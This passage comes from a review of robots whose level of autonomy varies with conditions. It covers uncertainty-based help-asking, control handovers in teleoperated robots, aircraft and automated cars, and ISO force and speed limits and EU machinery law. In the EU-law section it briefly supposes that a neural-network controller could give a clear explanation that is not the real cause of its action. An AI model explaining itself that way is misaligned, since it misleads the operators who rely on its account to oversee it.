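Another limitation is that the 85% target is an average over all scenarios. If four-fifths of requests are easy and always succeed, the robot can meet the target while failing three-quarters of the rest (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85). The method also doesn't distinguish a wrong snack from a metal bowl in the microwave, so a designer who wants to limit dangerous mistakes needs separate targets for them.

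Changing conditions are the biggest problem. If the robot moves to a kitchen with unfamiliar appliances, the 99 old scenarios no longer represent the new ones, so the 85% figure may no longer hold. The robot may only ask for help more often, but if the model gives a high score to one wrong option, the robot acts without asking. The method has no built-in warning that conditions have changed.

A robot's actions can change the conditions it faces next. Ren and colleagues handle this by ranking each whole sequence of steps by its lowest score. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) still considers it less plausible to assume that old and new cases are interchangeable when a task has several steps.

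Some newer methods are designed to reduce the number of questions the robot asks. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce shorter lists of options. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) first infers what the user might mean and then which actions would suit each meaning. This makes the model less overconfident, so the robot needs fewer options to reach the same target. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), a robot looking for an object checks the remaining candidates with the user until it finds the right one.

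Many newer robots use models that turn camera images and instructions directly into motor commands, rather than choosing from a list, and errors can build up gradually as the arm drifts. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small program to recognise the pattern of uncertainty that comes before a failure. In failed runs, it called for help at 47% of steps, compared with 12% for a conformal threshold. In successful runs, the figures were 5% and 3%. An expert had to label every step of the training runs, and the program lacks KnowNo's guarantee.

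Other researchers are trying to keep the guarantee valid when conditions change. *When Environments Shift* (2026) and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) both use robust forms of conformal prediction, which generally allow for a limited amount of change by being more cautious. Someone still has to estimate how much conditions will change, and the guarantee holds only if the actual change doesn't exceed that estimate.

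### How blind users' choices changed over three weeks

People's preferences can change, and so can their surroundings. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026), six people, five blind and one with low vision, walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot once a week for three weeks. The robot steered itself but couldn't get past a crowd or an object in a narrow passage. When it was blocked, the user could speak to people nearby or press a button to have the robot ask them to move or help.

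The table shows how often each person left the talking to the robot:

| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 21 | 0% | 57% | 13% |
| Woman, 66 | 83% | 88% | 93% |
| Man, 69 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 54 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The average rose from 48% to 77% in the second week and then stayed there. Participants also agreed more strongly over time that the robot should do the asking.

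Crowds and noise were an important reason for letting the robot speak. Several people found that its voice carried better than their own. The 54-year-old preferred to speak for himself when only two or three people were in the way, but found this difficult in larger crowds. The 21-year-old at first insisted on doing whatever a sighted person could do. He used the robot in the second week because the museum was noisy and people couldn't hear him, then mostly went back to speaking for himself. His percentages appear to come from only seven or eight occasions a week, so the change could partly be chance.

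Personality also mattered. The 18-year-old always used the robot because she disliked calling out to strangers.

The study can't separate the effect of crowding from that of experience, because the number of visitors varied from day to day and the second session took place on a different floor. But it shows that first impressions are a poor basis for setting a robot's behaviour. A robot permanently set to each person's preference from the first session would have been badly wrong about two of the six people a week later.

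Participants also learned when to do nothing. The robot announced every obstacle, but they acted on only 24% to 71% of the announcements, depending on the session. Some came to recognise that when the robot made small back-and-forth movements, it was searching for a way through, and they waited for it to finish.

### Ambiguous and private signals

Involuntary signals such as sweating are a questionable basis for control because the user can't choose whether to give them, as she can with a button press. The problem is worse when a signal is ambiguous, like a smile that can mean pleasure or confusion. Vogelgesang and colleagues, who built emotion recognition into StretchBot, advise against relying on it alone.

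Collecting these signals also intrudes on the user's privacy. A microphone used to detect chewing picks up vibrations from speech, and a camera used to detect discomfort films the user's face at every meal. The data could reveal tiredness or illness to a caregiver or an insurer, and someone who depends on the robot for meals may not feel free to refuse the monitoring.

Explicit cues that the user can cancel avoid much of this. Pressing the guide robot's button reveals only that she wants it to speak, and she can speak for herself the next time. However, explicit cues take effort, and opening one's mouth to call the fork is awkward during a conversation. They can also be ambiguous, as the instruction about the bowl was. Some people can't reliably speak or press a button.

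A feeding robot could combine the two. The user would switch on automatic timing at the start of a meal and could cancel it with a simple gesture. As suggested earlier, signs of chewing, talking or discomfort could make the robot more cautious but never less. If the robot processed these signals itself and deleted them immediately, it would also expose less of her private life, though she would have to trust the manufacturer's claim that it did.

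## Handing control back and forth: remote robots and automated cars

When a feeding robot detects a cough and stops, its user doesn't have to do anything. With other machines, a person has to take control when the level of autonomy changes, sometimes at short notice. Researchers have studied these handovers most closely in remote-controlled robots and in cars that drive themselves part of the time.

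### What makes the software switch

After the 2011 tsunami, workers at the Fukushima nuclear plant steered robots through the damaged buildings for hours at a time, in hazmat suits and with only brief training. The robots had some autonomous abilities, but nobody trusted those abilities enough to use them. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) describes a robot with two levels of autonomy for this kind of work. The operator drives it with a joypad in teleoperation, and it drives itself to a point on a map in autonomy. Under mixed-initiative control, either the operator or a program called the control switcher can change the level.

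The switcher tracks how well the robot is progressing. A route planner calculates how fast the robot would be heading for its goal under ideal conditions, and the switcher subtracts the actual speed. It then keeps a running average of the shortfall:

$$E_t = 0.06\,e_t + 0.94\,E_{t-1}$$

Here e is the latest shortfall and E is the average, both in metres per second. The small weight on the latest value stops a brief pause from triggering a switch. Whichever level is active, the switcher changes it when the average reaches about 0.07, unless the robot is reversing, because whoever is driving is then probably trying to get out of a tight space.

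Suppose the operator is driving the robot well, then looks away and lets go of the joypad. The shortfall jumps to its maximum of 0.1, and after n updates its average is 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ). The average passes 0.07 at the 20th update, and the robot starts driving itself.

Chiou and colleagues chose these numbers by replaying runs from an earlier experiment in which only the operator could switch, and finding the settings that best reproduced the operators' timing. The switcher therefore roughly matches how much delay people tolerate before they switch. But it can't distinguish a neglected robot from one whose operator has stopped to look at something.

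### Two disaster-response experiments

In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. In one area, artificial noise disrupted the robot's laser sensor, which made the robot worse at driving itself. In another, the operator had to judge whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes matched, which made the operator's driving worse. In the second experiment, 12 people used a real robot to search three areas of a university building for hazard signs and for stuffed animals, which stood for victims. They also had to mark what they found on a floor plan.

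| Average per run | Joypad only | Operator switches | Either switches | Software switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: time | not tested | 419 s | 374 s | 392 s |
| Simulation: workload (0–100) | not tested | 44 | 33 | 29 |
| Simulation: number of switches | not tested | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Real robot: time | 366 s | 328 s | 350 s | not tested |
| Real robot: workload (0–100) | 39 | 26 | 30 | not tested |
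| Real robot: number of switches | none | 9.1 | 15.1 | not tested |

The simulation comparison that seems to favour mixed initiative isn't fair, because the same people had tested operator switching in the same arena seven months earlier and so had more practice by the time they tried the other versions. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that people couldn't have got better at switching in the version where only the software switched, but they could still have got better at driving. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative run, which is very little to explain a gain of 44 seconds.

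The switcher may have helped indirectly, by freeing people's attention even if it rarely acted. People finished the shape puzzles as fast as when they had nothing else to do, and most told the researchers that they trusted the switcher to step in if they neglected the robot.

The second experiment is more reliable because everyone tried all three versions in a varied order. Operators were 38 seconds faster and found the work easier when they could switch than when they had only the joypad. Their time with mixed initiative did not differ significantly from their time with either of the other versions.

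This is good evidence against teleoperating a robot all the time. The team's earlier simulation also found that letting the operator switch modes could beat both teleoperation and full autonomy. But all these tasks included periods when the robot drove badly and periods when the person was busy, and switching helps most under those conditions. In an empty corridor, a robot that always drove itself might do as well as one that switched.

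### When person and machine undo each other's switches

Chiou and colleagues saw a problem with the real robot that they call conflict for control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The switcher treated this as poor progress and turned on autonomy, so the robot began to leave. The operator then took back control, and the shortfall in progress started to build up again.

The number of switches fits this account. Mixed-initiative runs had six more switches than runs in which only the operator could switch. The switcher made 3.4 of these, so the operators must have made about 2.6 more than usual, presumably to undo some of the switcher's. The switcher couldn't act for a couple of seconds after each switch, but that wasn't long enough to prevent the conflict.

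Runs with more software switches also took longer. The conflict may have slowed people down, or the software may have switched more often for people who were already slow.

The switcher was designed on the assumption that the operator is willing to give up or accept control, and that whoever receives it will do better. Neither assumption holds when someone is reading a sign. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) gave the switcher more information about the operator. A webcam tracked the operator's head to tell whether they were looking at the screen, and another program estimated where they were driving the robot.

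The new switcher checks a list of rules in order of priority. If the robot is driving itself and the operator is looking away, the robot keeps driving. If the operator looks away while steering a moving robot, the robot takes over. If the operator is watching and seems to be exploring something, the switcher does not intervene. It checks the robot's progress only after applying these rules.

Thirteen people tried the old and new switchers in a simulated disaster site. With the new one, conflicts fell from 9.9 to 4.8 per run by the experimenters' count, and from 9.0 to 3.9 by the participants' own. Collisions fell from 1.23 to 0.23 per run, and ten people had none with the new switcher, compared with five with the old one. The paper gives the p-value for collisions as 0.23, but its test statistic implies about 0.023, so the drop is probably significant. Time and workload didn't change significantly.

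Knowing what the operator is doing helps, but a run lasted about four and a half minutes, so there was still roughly one conflict a minute. Panagopoulos and colleagues also didn't test a version in which only the operator could switch, which would have avoided these conflicts. Other researchers have tried to reduce them by requiring the other party's consent to each switch, or by having the person and the software negotiate, with each giving way over time.

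The new rules also let the robot increase its own autonomy when the operator looks away. This conflicts with the compromise suggested earlier for feeding robots, which would let them become more cautious on their own but not less. A robot in a disaster zone may be right to risk driving on because time matters, but if it were carrying something dangerous, it would do better to stop and wait.

### Switching when the person is overloaded

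A machine can also switch control according to how busy the person is. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 US Army aviators who did four cockpit-like tasks at once on a desktop computer. A model estimated their workload from the combination of tasks they faced. When the estimate got too high, the system suggested automating a task or automated it without asking. When the estimate got too low, the system suggested handing a task back or did so without asking.

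The researchers froze the simulation at random moments and asked the pilots what was going on. These are the average scores, from 0 to 1:

| What the questions measured | Display | Pilot decides | System decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation | Simple | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Understanding the situation | Detailed | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Noticing the current state | Simple | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Noticing the current state | Detailed | 0.60 | 0.66 |

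Pilots understood much more when they made the decision, although they noticed slightly less about the current state of the instruments. One of the questions about understanding asked which tasks the system had recently automated, which is easier to remember for someone who has just approved the change. The result still matters, because people need this knowledge to avoid acting on the wrong idea of who is in control.

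The pilots whose tasks the system reassigned without their approval also couldn't reverse the change. The study therefore can't show whether the harm came from the lack of approval or the lack of an override. A third version, in which the system reassigned tasks without approval but the pilot could reverse the change, would have separated the two.

Vogl and colleagues recommend a simple display because they found that pilots' workload increased with the detailed one, which showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching. That finding is less convincing because the pilots rated their own workload at about 61 out of 100 on average with either display, and the multitasking scores in the published table seem to favour the detailed one.

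*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) reports that people operating a robot in a simulated office were more efficient and had less workload when the robot, rather than the operator, started the switches in control. But they were less aware of the situation when the robot did so.

Robots can respond to people's workload without changing who is in charge. Aygun, Fu and colleagues had pairs of people maintain a virtual space station with the help of two robots in *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*. The robots patrolled the station and reported which wing had a broken power tube. In one version, when either person's pupils indicated high workload, the robots also named the exact tube, waited beside it and reminded people to come. The 13 pairs repaired on average 8.5 of 24 tubes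 with these adaptive robots and 4.5 with robots that didn't adapt.

But the adaptive robots spent 80% of their time in this more helpful mode. A robot that always named the broken tube might have done as well without measuring anyone's pupils. Aygun and colleagues argue that constant help would have been worse, because a robot waiting by one tube can't look for others, but they didn't test it.

Designers may also be able to avoid distinct switches by letting the user adjust the path of a robot that drives itself. Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing but Not Caring*, compared this with a switch between manual and automatic driving in two studies of 20 people each. Users were about as efficient with either method, and adjusting the path didn't significantly reduce their workload. For telepresence robots at least, a switch that the user operates seems to have little disadvantage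 compared with continuous adjustment.

### Putting a price on each switch

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, build the cost of switching into the decision. Suppose that a machine is in control and that the rest of the task would go better by an amount Δ if a person took over. Trying to take over costs the person h in effort and attention, and succeeds with probability p. The attempt is worthwhile if:

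$$p\,\Delta > h, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \Delta > \frac{h}{p}$$

If h is 2, the benefit has to exceed 2.5 for an alert operator who succeeds 80% of the time, and 10 for a distracted operator who succeeds 20% of the time.

In their model, a takeover always succeeds if the machine also sends a request. The request adds a cost for the machine, say 1, so the handover is worthwhile whenever the benefit exceeds 3. A request therefore helps a distracted operator most and an alert one very little.

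In a simulation of a drone's altitude control, switching by this method had a lower total cost than leaving either party permanently in control. This supports varying control only if the designer knows the costs. Banik and Hovakimyan haven't measured p for real operators, and it probably changes from minute to minute.

### Cars that drive themselves under certain conditions

Driving automation is the most widely used technology whose level of autonomy depends on conditions. Engineers specify in advance the roads, speeds and weather in which a system may drive, but the car still has to detect current conditions, such as rain.

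UN Regulation 157, which many countries use to approve automated lane-keeping systems, limits their use to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The first version, in force since 2021, allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in 2023. While the system is driving, the driver doesn't have to watch the road but must be able to take over. Before the car leaves the conditions the system is designed for, it issues a takeover request, which warns the driver to resume control.

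At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres every second. If the driver takes 3 seconds to respond, the car covers 108 metres before anyone is steering it. If the driver has been watching a film and takes 12 seconds, it covers 433 metres.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies to find out what affects how quickly drivers take back control. On average, drivers were faster in urgent situations and when they weren't holding a device or looking at something else. They were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, or if they got a sound or vibration instead of only a visual warning.

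Zhang and colleagues also found that the spread of takeover times rises with the average, so conditions that slow down the typical driver slow down the slowest drivers by more seconds. For example, if the standard deviation is always half the average, a driver two standard deviations slower than average takes 6 seconds when the average is 3, and 12 seconds when the average is 6.

A car that gives the average driver just enough time to take over gives many others too little. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), a later presentation of the results, Martens and Zhang stress that the analysis used each study's average, so individual drivers could have been much slower. They describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times. Participants also knew they were in an experiment, and people may react more slowly after months of uneventful driving.

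A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one. Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis reviewed 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times went with harder acceleration and less steady lane-keeping, according to a summary by the Greek road-safety observatory NRSO. Rushing could cause this, but so could the emergency, since a sudden obstacle makes people react faster and swerve harder.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on how much time drivers need to take over from an automated car. Too little time can make the takeover unsafe and uncomfortable, but too much may make drivers less alert.

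The difficulty depends partly on the level of autonomy before the handover. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes the "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. An earlier meta-analysis found that as automation did more of a task, people had less work and performed better while it functioned, but were less aware of the situation and performed worse when they had to resume control. A fixed high level of autonomy has the same problem if the machine still relies on a person to take over when it fails.

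### What happens if the driver doesn't respond

Under Regulation 157, if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must bring itself to a stop with its hazard lights on, which the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting this, but it may start immediately after a severe failure. It must also brake or swerve by itself to avoid an imminent collision.

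At a steady 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the limit for a normal minimum risk manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. If the car's operating conditions are known to end at a motorway exit, it must therefore issue its takeover request at least 524 metres before the exit to be able to stop in time. The film-watcher, who needs 12 seconds, would take over after the car had started braking.

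The 10 seconds give most drivers a chance to take over, though some may need longer. If the driver doesn't take over, the car stops automatically. A stationary car in a motorway lane is also dangerous, so the automatic stop is a fallback and doesn't replace a good handover.

Commercial driving systems differ in how much they depend on the driver. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot lets drivers look away from the road, and Germany's vehicle authority approved it in December 2024 for motorway speeds of up to 95 km/h. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, but drivers have to keep watching. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance systems that require this attention and leaves the driver responsible throughout.

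Waymo's driverless taxis don't need anyone in the car to take over. Remote staff can send advice about a confusing scene, but the car continues to drive itself. UN negotiators have drafted broader rules that include vehicles without a driver. The rules require the manufacturer to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in its operating conditions.

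### Mode confusion

Even a driver with plenty of time can misunderstand what the car is doing and make a mistake. In some cars, turning the steering wheel switches off automatic steering but leaves automatic speed control on. Thinking that both are still on, or that both are off, is an example of mode confusion.

The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013, which the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, is one of the best-documented examples. The plane was too high on its approach, and the pilot selected an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. To stop the climb, he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which controls engine power, to a mode that no longer maintained the plane's speed.

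The crew didn't notice the change and expected the autothrottle to keep the plane fast enough. The plane slowed to about 103 knots, against a target of 137, and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The investigators also blamed the crew for managing the descent badly, not monitoring the speed and aborting the landing too late, so mode confusion was only part of the cause.

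The pilot triggered the fatal mode change himself, as a side effect of something else he wanted to do. Allowing only the person to switch modes therefore doesn't prevent mode confusion. The person also has to know that they have switched and which tasks they now have to do.

Announcements can help, but people miss them. In the two-armed robot experiment described earlier, Liang and colleagues made the control handles give a physical cue whenever the robot took over an arm, and some people still fought it. Chiou and colleagues used a siren like an aircraft's engine-failure alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice. Those alerts are reasonable for a robot whose software switches a few times per run, but wearers would probably not tolerate them from a wearable arm that changes its level every few seconds.

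### What carries over to robots near the body

The biggest difference between a car and a feeding robot is how easily each can stop. A fork moving at 10 cm per second and slowing at 1 metre per second squared stops in a tenth of a second, after travelling half a centimetre. The robot can stop first and then ask for help, which a car in the fast lane can't safely do, so designers of slow robots rarely need to work out how many seconds a distracted person takes to resume control.

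But a slow robot doesn't always give its user more time than a car gives its driver. If the robot keeps moving while it waits for her answer, the fork travels the last 30 cm to her mouth in 3 seconds, about as long as the quicker driver took to respond. And stopping can be unsafe when the fork is already in her mouth, as it can be when the arm is stirring the fondue.

Conflict for control could arise with an extra arm in almost the same way. Suppose the mechanic is using hers to hold a lamp over an engine while she looks for a leak. Software that measured only progress could classify the arm as stuck and move it to the next task, and she would pull it back. Near her face, each reversal could be dangerous as well as annoying. The software could instead suggest a change and let her decide, as Vogl's system did in half of the conditions. In Chiou's experiment with a real robot, letting both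 the software and the operator switch control had no clear benefit over letting only the operator do so.

She would also face far more changes than a driver. A car may hand over control once or twice on a journey, but under the three-zone policy a wearable arm can change its level of autonomy several times while passing one screwdriver. If she had to approve or even notice each change, the arm would save her little effort.

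Body zones have an advantage over the modes of a cockpit or a car because the wearer can tell which rule applies by looking at where the arm is, if the zones are simple enough to remember. This wouldn't work behind her back, or for changes based on her heart rate or the software's confidence, which she can't see. Nobody seems to have tested whether people wearing an arm keep track of its level of autonomy this way. A simple test would be to stop the arm at random moments, as Vogl and colleagues stopped their simulation, and ask the wearer what it is allowed to do next.

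## Safety standards and European law: what may already vary with the situation

In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It sets different safety limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body, so a robot may press harder on a thigh than on a cheek.

In 2025, ISO moved most of the specification into its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues compared the two texts in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) and found that the force and pressure values had stayed the same. The values are in an annex that is formally only guidance, but the binding text refers to it. Companies that install robots must now measure contact forces and pressures. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative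 robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the whole job, because the same arm can be harmless with a foam block and dangerous with a knife.

These values may change. *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body, lists a successor document on biomechanical limits that has been in preparation since June 2025.

### Force limits based on pain

The limits come largely from a study of when pressure begins to hurt. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, German accident insurers and the University of Mainz ran the study, using a small angular plunger to apply the pressure. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the researchers tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body.

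The study covered only slow, sustained pressure. People tolerate brief impacts better, so the specification doubles the limits for contact that lasts less than half a second and leaves the body part free to move away. For the back of the hand, the limit is 280 newtons for the first half-second and 140 newtons after that, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022).

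This doubling doesn't apply to the face or skull. The limit for the face is 65 newtons however brief the contact, and the 2025 standard requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the face or head. A likely reason is that pain there is an unreliable sign of danger. For example, a blow that barely hurts the cheek could blind someone if it landed a few centimetres higher.

People wearing robotic arms also wanted the most caution near the face, but wanted much more caution near their elbows than the pain limits require.

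The limits may not suit everyone, because the study tested healthy adults, and many users of feeding robots have reduced sensation or can't pull away. ISO 10218-2 also excludes workplaces open to the public (ISO, 2025) and, according to Hartmann and colleagues, medical and domestic uses. CSA Group's *ISO/TS 15066:2016* (2016) notes that the principles can still be useful for other robots. The feeding robot that Nanavati and colleagues tested at real meals had a far stricter limit, stopping at 1 newton while approaching the face.

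### From a force limit to a speed limit

The force of a collision can't be measured before it happens, so engineers convert the force limit into a maximum speed for the robot. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue.

When the robot hits a hand, some of its energy pushes the hand away and the rest squeezes the tissue. The energy that squeezes the tissue is ½μv², where v is the robot's speed relative to the hand and μ is the combined effective mass:

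$$\mu = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}}$$

Here m_R is the effective mass of the robot and m_H that of the body part. A spring with stiffness k stores energy of F²/2k when the force on it is F. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within the limit:

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it is carrying. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg tool therefore counts as 12 kg. With the values for brief contact, its speed limits are:

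| Body part | Force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass of body part | Combined mass μ | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.57 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 9.2 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 3.2 kg | 0.13 m/s |

For the hand, the stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre, so v = 280/√(0.571 × 75,000) = 1.35 metres per second. The robot may move more than twice as fast near the hand as near the chest, even though both have the same force limit and the chest is softer. This is because the hand is light and gets knocked aside, so it absorbs less of the impact than the chest, which stays in place.

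The object's shape also matters. Zanella and colleagues point out that the force limits are usually based on a contact area of no more than one square centimetre, and that the safe speed is proportional to the area. If the mechanic's extra arm holds a screwdriver with a tip of a tenth of a square centimetre, the arm's maximum speed should be roughly a tenth of the value in the table.

The robot's posture matters too, because an arm is harder to stop in some directions than in others. Estimating the effective mass as half the moving mass makes the limit too strict in some postures and too loose in others. A controller can calculate the effective mass more accurately, but it needs the direction of the blow and a good model of the arm.

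### When the body part can't move away

A blow from above traps a hand resting on a workbench, because the bench stops the hand from moving away. The specification therefore applies the limit for sustained contact, 140 newtons, which halves the permitted speed to 0.68 metres per second.

Zanella and colleagues argue that this isn't cautious enough, because the formula still assumes that the hand can move. If it can't, the combined mass is the robot's full 12 kg and the limit falls much further:

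$$v = \frac{140}{\sqrt{12 \times 75{,}000}} = 0.15 \text{ m/s}$$

At 0.68 metres per second, the same model predicts a force of about 640 newtons on the trapped hand, more than four times the limit. The model is crude because it treats tissue as a perfect spring, but the physics behind the objection is sound. Measuring the force on a real robot, as the 2025 standard requires, should reveal the excessive force if someone tests this situation.

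Engineers can also disagree about which limit applies. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner et al., 2022) found that the specification defines the two kinds of contact in more than one way. One definition depends only on whether the body part can move, while another also depends on how long the contact lasts. A blow to a trapped hand begins with a short peak in force, so one engineer might allow 280 newtons for that peak and another only 140. In the trapped-hand calculation, using the lower figure reduces the speed limit from 0.30 to 0.15 metres per second.

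So even when engineers write the table in advance, they need sensors or careful planning to determine which row applies. For a feeding robot, a user whose head is against a headrest is closer to the trapped case than to the free one.

### Speed that depends on distance

Robots can also protect people by stopping before they touch them, which engineers call speed and separation monitoring. The robot must slow down as a person gets closer, so that it always has room to stop. The 2025 standard makes the calculation of the required distance binding.

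*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) rearranges it to give the robot's maximum speed towards the person:

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a T)^2 + 2a(S - C)} - aT - v_h$$

S is the distance to the person, v_h is how fast the person is approaching, a is how hard the robot can brake, T is its reaction time and C is a margin for sensor error. Suppose someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and has a margin of 10 cm:

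| Distance to the person | Maximum speed towards them |
|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.57 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.34 m/s |
| 50 cm | 0.51 m/s |
| 26 cm | 0 |

The robot has to be stationary when the person is 26 cm away, because the person moves 16 cm while the robot reacts and the margin adds another 10 cm.

This method can't protect someone from a robotic arm she is wearing. The arm's base is fixed to her body and its hand often works within a few centimetres of hers, so the method would hardly ever let the arm move. A feeding robot, which has to reach the user's mouth, has the same problem, so both robots need limits on contact instead.

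The method can also stop robots more often than necessary. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute this to cautious assumptions, such as treating the person's speed as constant. They use the person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap that would remain if the robot started to brake. Of the two versions they tried, the one that slowed the robot and kept it near its planned path had a 63% smaller average path error.

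Force limits cause the opposite problem. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), most methods that use them assume that contact is always possible, so the robot moves slowly even when everyone is far away. Some researchers therefore have the robot switch between the distance formula and force limits depending on how far away people are. With the numbers above, a 12 kg robot that might hit a person's face could use the distance formula beyond about 32 cm and stay below 0.13 metres per second when closer.

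### The cost of assuming the worst

Zanella and colleagues calculated how much faster a robot can move when it has information about its situation. They used a model of the Franka Emika Panda, a lightweight research arm, without a tool. Without information about what the arm might hit, its speed limit has to be the one for a face, 0.15 metres per second. If the face might also be trapped, the limit is 0.10 metres per second.

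An arm could average 1.55 metres per second if its controller had its effective mass and data showing that it could only hit the chest and that the person could move back. This is about 15 times the other arm's speed, so it would move 30 cm in 0.2 seconds instead of 3.

Most of the gain comes from knowing which body part the arm could hit. Starting from 0.10, ruling out a trapped face lets the arm move about 1.5 times as fast. Knowing that it could only hit the chest multiplies that speed by almost six, and using the arm's true effective mass multiplies it again by about 1.8. This is good evidence that one fixed speed limit slows the arm considerably, although it comes from a calculation, not a test with people working alongside a robot.

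The faster arm also depends heavily on its sensors. The chest limit is about 0.88 metres per second, calculated with the specification's estimate of the robot's mass. If the arm moves at that speed and hits a face instead, the model predicts a force of about 380 newtons, nearly six times the limit for the face. A person could cause this error in a fraction of a second by leaning forward. Zanella and colleagues note that most factories still assume the worst case, partly because the sensors aren't reliable enough and partly because many smaller companies prefer a simple, cheap system.

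### What the standards do not vary

The standards vary how fast the robot may move and how much force it may use, but they don't determine its autonomy level, meaning who makes the decisions. A robot that asks for approval before every movement has the same speed limit near a person's chest as one that never asks.

The safety standards are still a useful precedent for varying autonomy, because they show that safety rules can depend on body location without leaving the choice to the robot. Engineers set the limits and the method of calculation before work starts. During work, the robot only has to measure a distance or identify a body part and apply the right limit.

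The 2025 standard also protects these settings. Hartmann and colleagues report new requirements for verifying the safety configuration, for checksums that reveal whether a setting has changed, and for protection against unauthorised changes. The same measures could protect a table of autonomy levels for the mechanic's arm.

### The EU's rules for machines

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, deals more directly with autonomy. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its definition of machinery covers linked parts that a motor moves for a specific purpose, so it should include a wearable robotic arm. The regulation excludes some household appliances, possibly including certain domestic robots, and cars approved under their own rules.

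The regulation has special requirements for machines designed to run at "varying levels of autonomy" and whose behaviour or logic is at least partly "self-evolving". It doesn't define either phrase. But an arm that switches between "act" and "ask" according to a fixed table varies its autonomy without evolving, so it probably falls outside these requirements. A robot that learns from its user and changes its own rules much more clearly falls under them.

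Such a machine must, where relevant, respond appropriately to people, including their words, gestures, facial expressions and body movements. It must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, "such as what it is going to do and why". A robot that follows a table of rules can easily give a reason, such as "asking because this movement ends at your face". If a large neural network chooses the movements, the system may produce an equally clear explanation that doesn't give the real cause.

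The control system must not let the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". This rule is easy to apply to an arm that passes tools, but harder to apply to the muscle stimulator described earlier, in which a language model works out how to help with whatever the user asks. The stimulator's table of joint limits defines its movement space, but its task is largely undefined.

The regulation also requires that the machine can be corrected "at all times" to keep it safe, but it doesn't specify who must be able to do this or how quickly. The user of a feeding robot could pause the fork. A muscle stimulator's pulse can be too fast for the user to stop, so the manufacturer would presumably have to limit it beforehand.

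Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and to keep the data for a year. A separate log of changes to safety software must cover five years. Both records are meant to let authorities check that the machine complies with the regulation. The decision data could also serve as evidence after an accident, but only if it included each change of autonomy level.

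Under the rules for ordinary machines, a machine with several operating modes that need different protective measures must have a selector that locks in each position, with one clearly identified mode per position. The manufacturer can instead use another method that restricts certain functions to certain operators, which suits adaptable control.

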